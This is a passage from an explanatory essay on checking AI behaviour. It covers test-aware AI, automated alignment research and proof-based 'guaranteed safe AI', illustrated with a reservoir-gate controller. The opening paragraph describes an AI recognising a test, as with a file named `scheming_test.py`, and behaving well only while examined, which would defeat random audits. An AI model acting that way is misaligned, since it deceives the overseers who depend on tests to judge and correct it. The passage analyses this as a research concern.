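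Finally, an AI may behave differently when someone is checking it. A payroll program normally does the same calculation whether or not it is being tested, but an AI that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent naming a test file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model under test. Random audits depend on the outputs people examine being similar to the rest, which may not be true if the AI can tell which ones they will examine.

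Automated alignment research can still be useful despite these differences. Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing tests can measure, and they accept that their results may not apply to research that's harder to judge. Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on that harder research. They see two possible ways forward: scalable oversight, and training on easier tasks in the hope that good behaviour carries over to harder ones. They think both still have serious unsolved problems.

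### Requiring proofs of safe behaviour

Another proposal is to require a proof before an AI can act. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right.

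Suppose an AI controls the gates of a reservoir. The specification is that the water never rises above 40 metres. In the world model, at most 400 cubic metres flow in each second and the open gates release 500. A verifier could prove, for every case in the model, that the water stays below 40 metres if the AI opens the gates whenever the level reaches 38.

The main objection is that the physical world may not match the model. If fallen trees block half the gates, the rest release only 250 cubic metres a second, and the reservoir can overflow even though the proof is correct. The world model is part of the trusted base, and no proof kernel can confirm that the model includes everything that matters.

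A supporter can reply that the model need not be exact. It could allow for gates that release anything from 250 to 500 cubic metres, and the verifier would then reject the original plan. Engineers could keep the water lower to leave room for a flood. The guarantee could also be a probability, such as a chance of overflow below one in a million each year. Sensors could compare the real water level with the model's prediction and hand control to a simple backup system if the two differ.

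These measures work well for a reservoir that fills over several days. They are less useful if harm happens quickly or there is no safe backup. Wider safety margins also rule out a greater number of useful actions, and somebody still has to decide how wide to make them.

The problem is greater for a general AI assistant, because nobody has equations that predict how a conversation will affect a person. A supporter can answer that developers should use general AI to build narrower systems, such as reservoir controllers, and require proofs for those. This would help where engineers already have good models and agreed safety limits, but it would leave the assistant without a guarantee.

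Modern AI models are also far too large for anyone to prove much about their behaviour directly. For the reservoir, a small checker could instead test each gate setting the AI proposes before the machinery moves, as with the certifying algorithms described earlier. The AI could then be as complex as its developers liked, provided it could not move the gates without the checker's approval.
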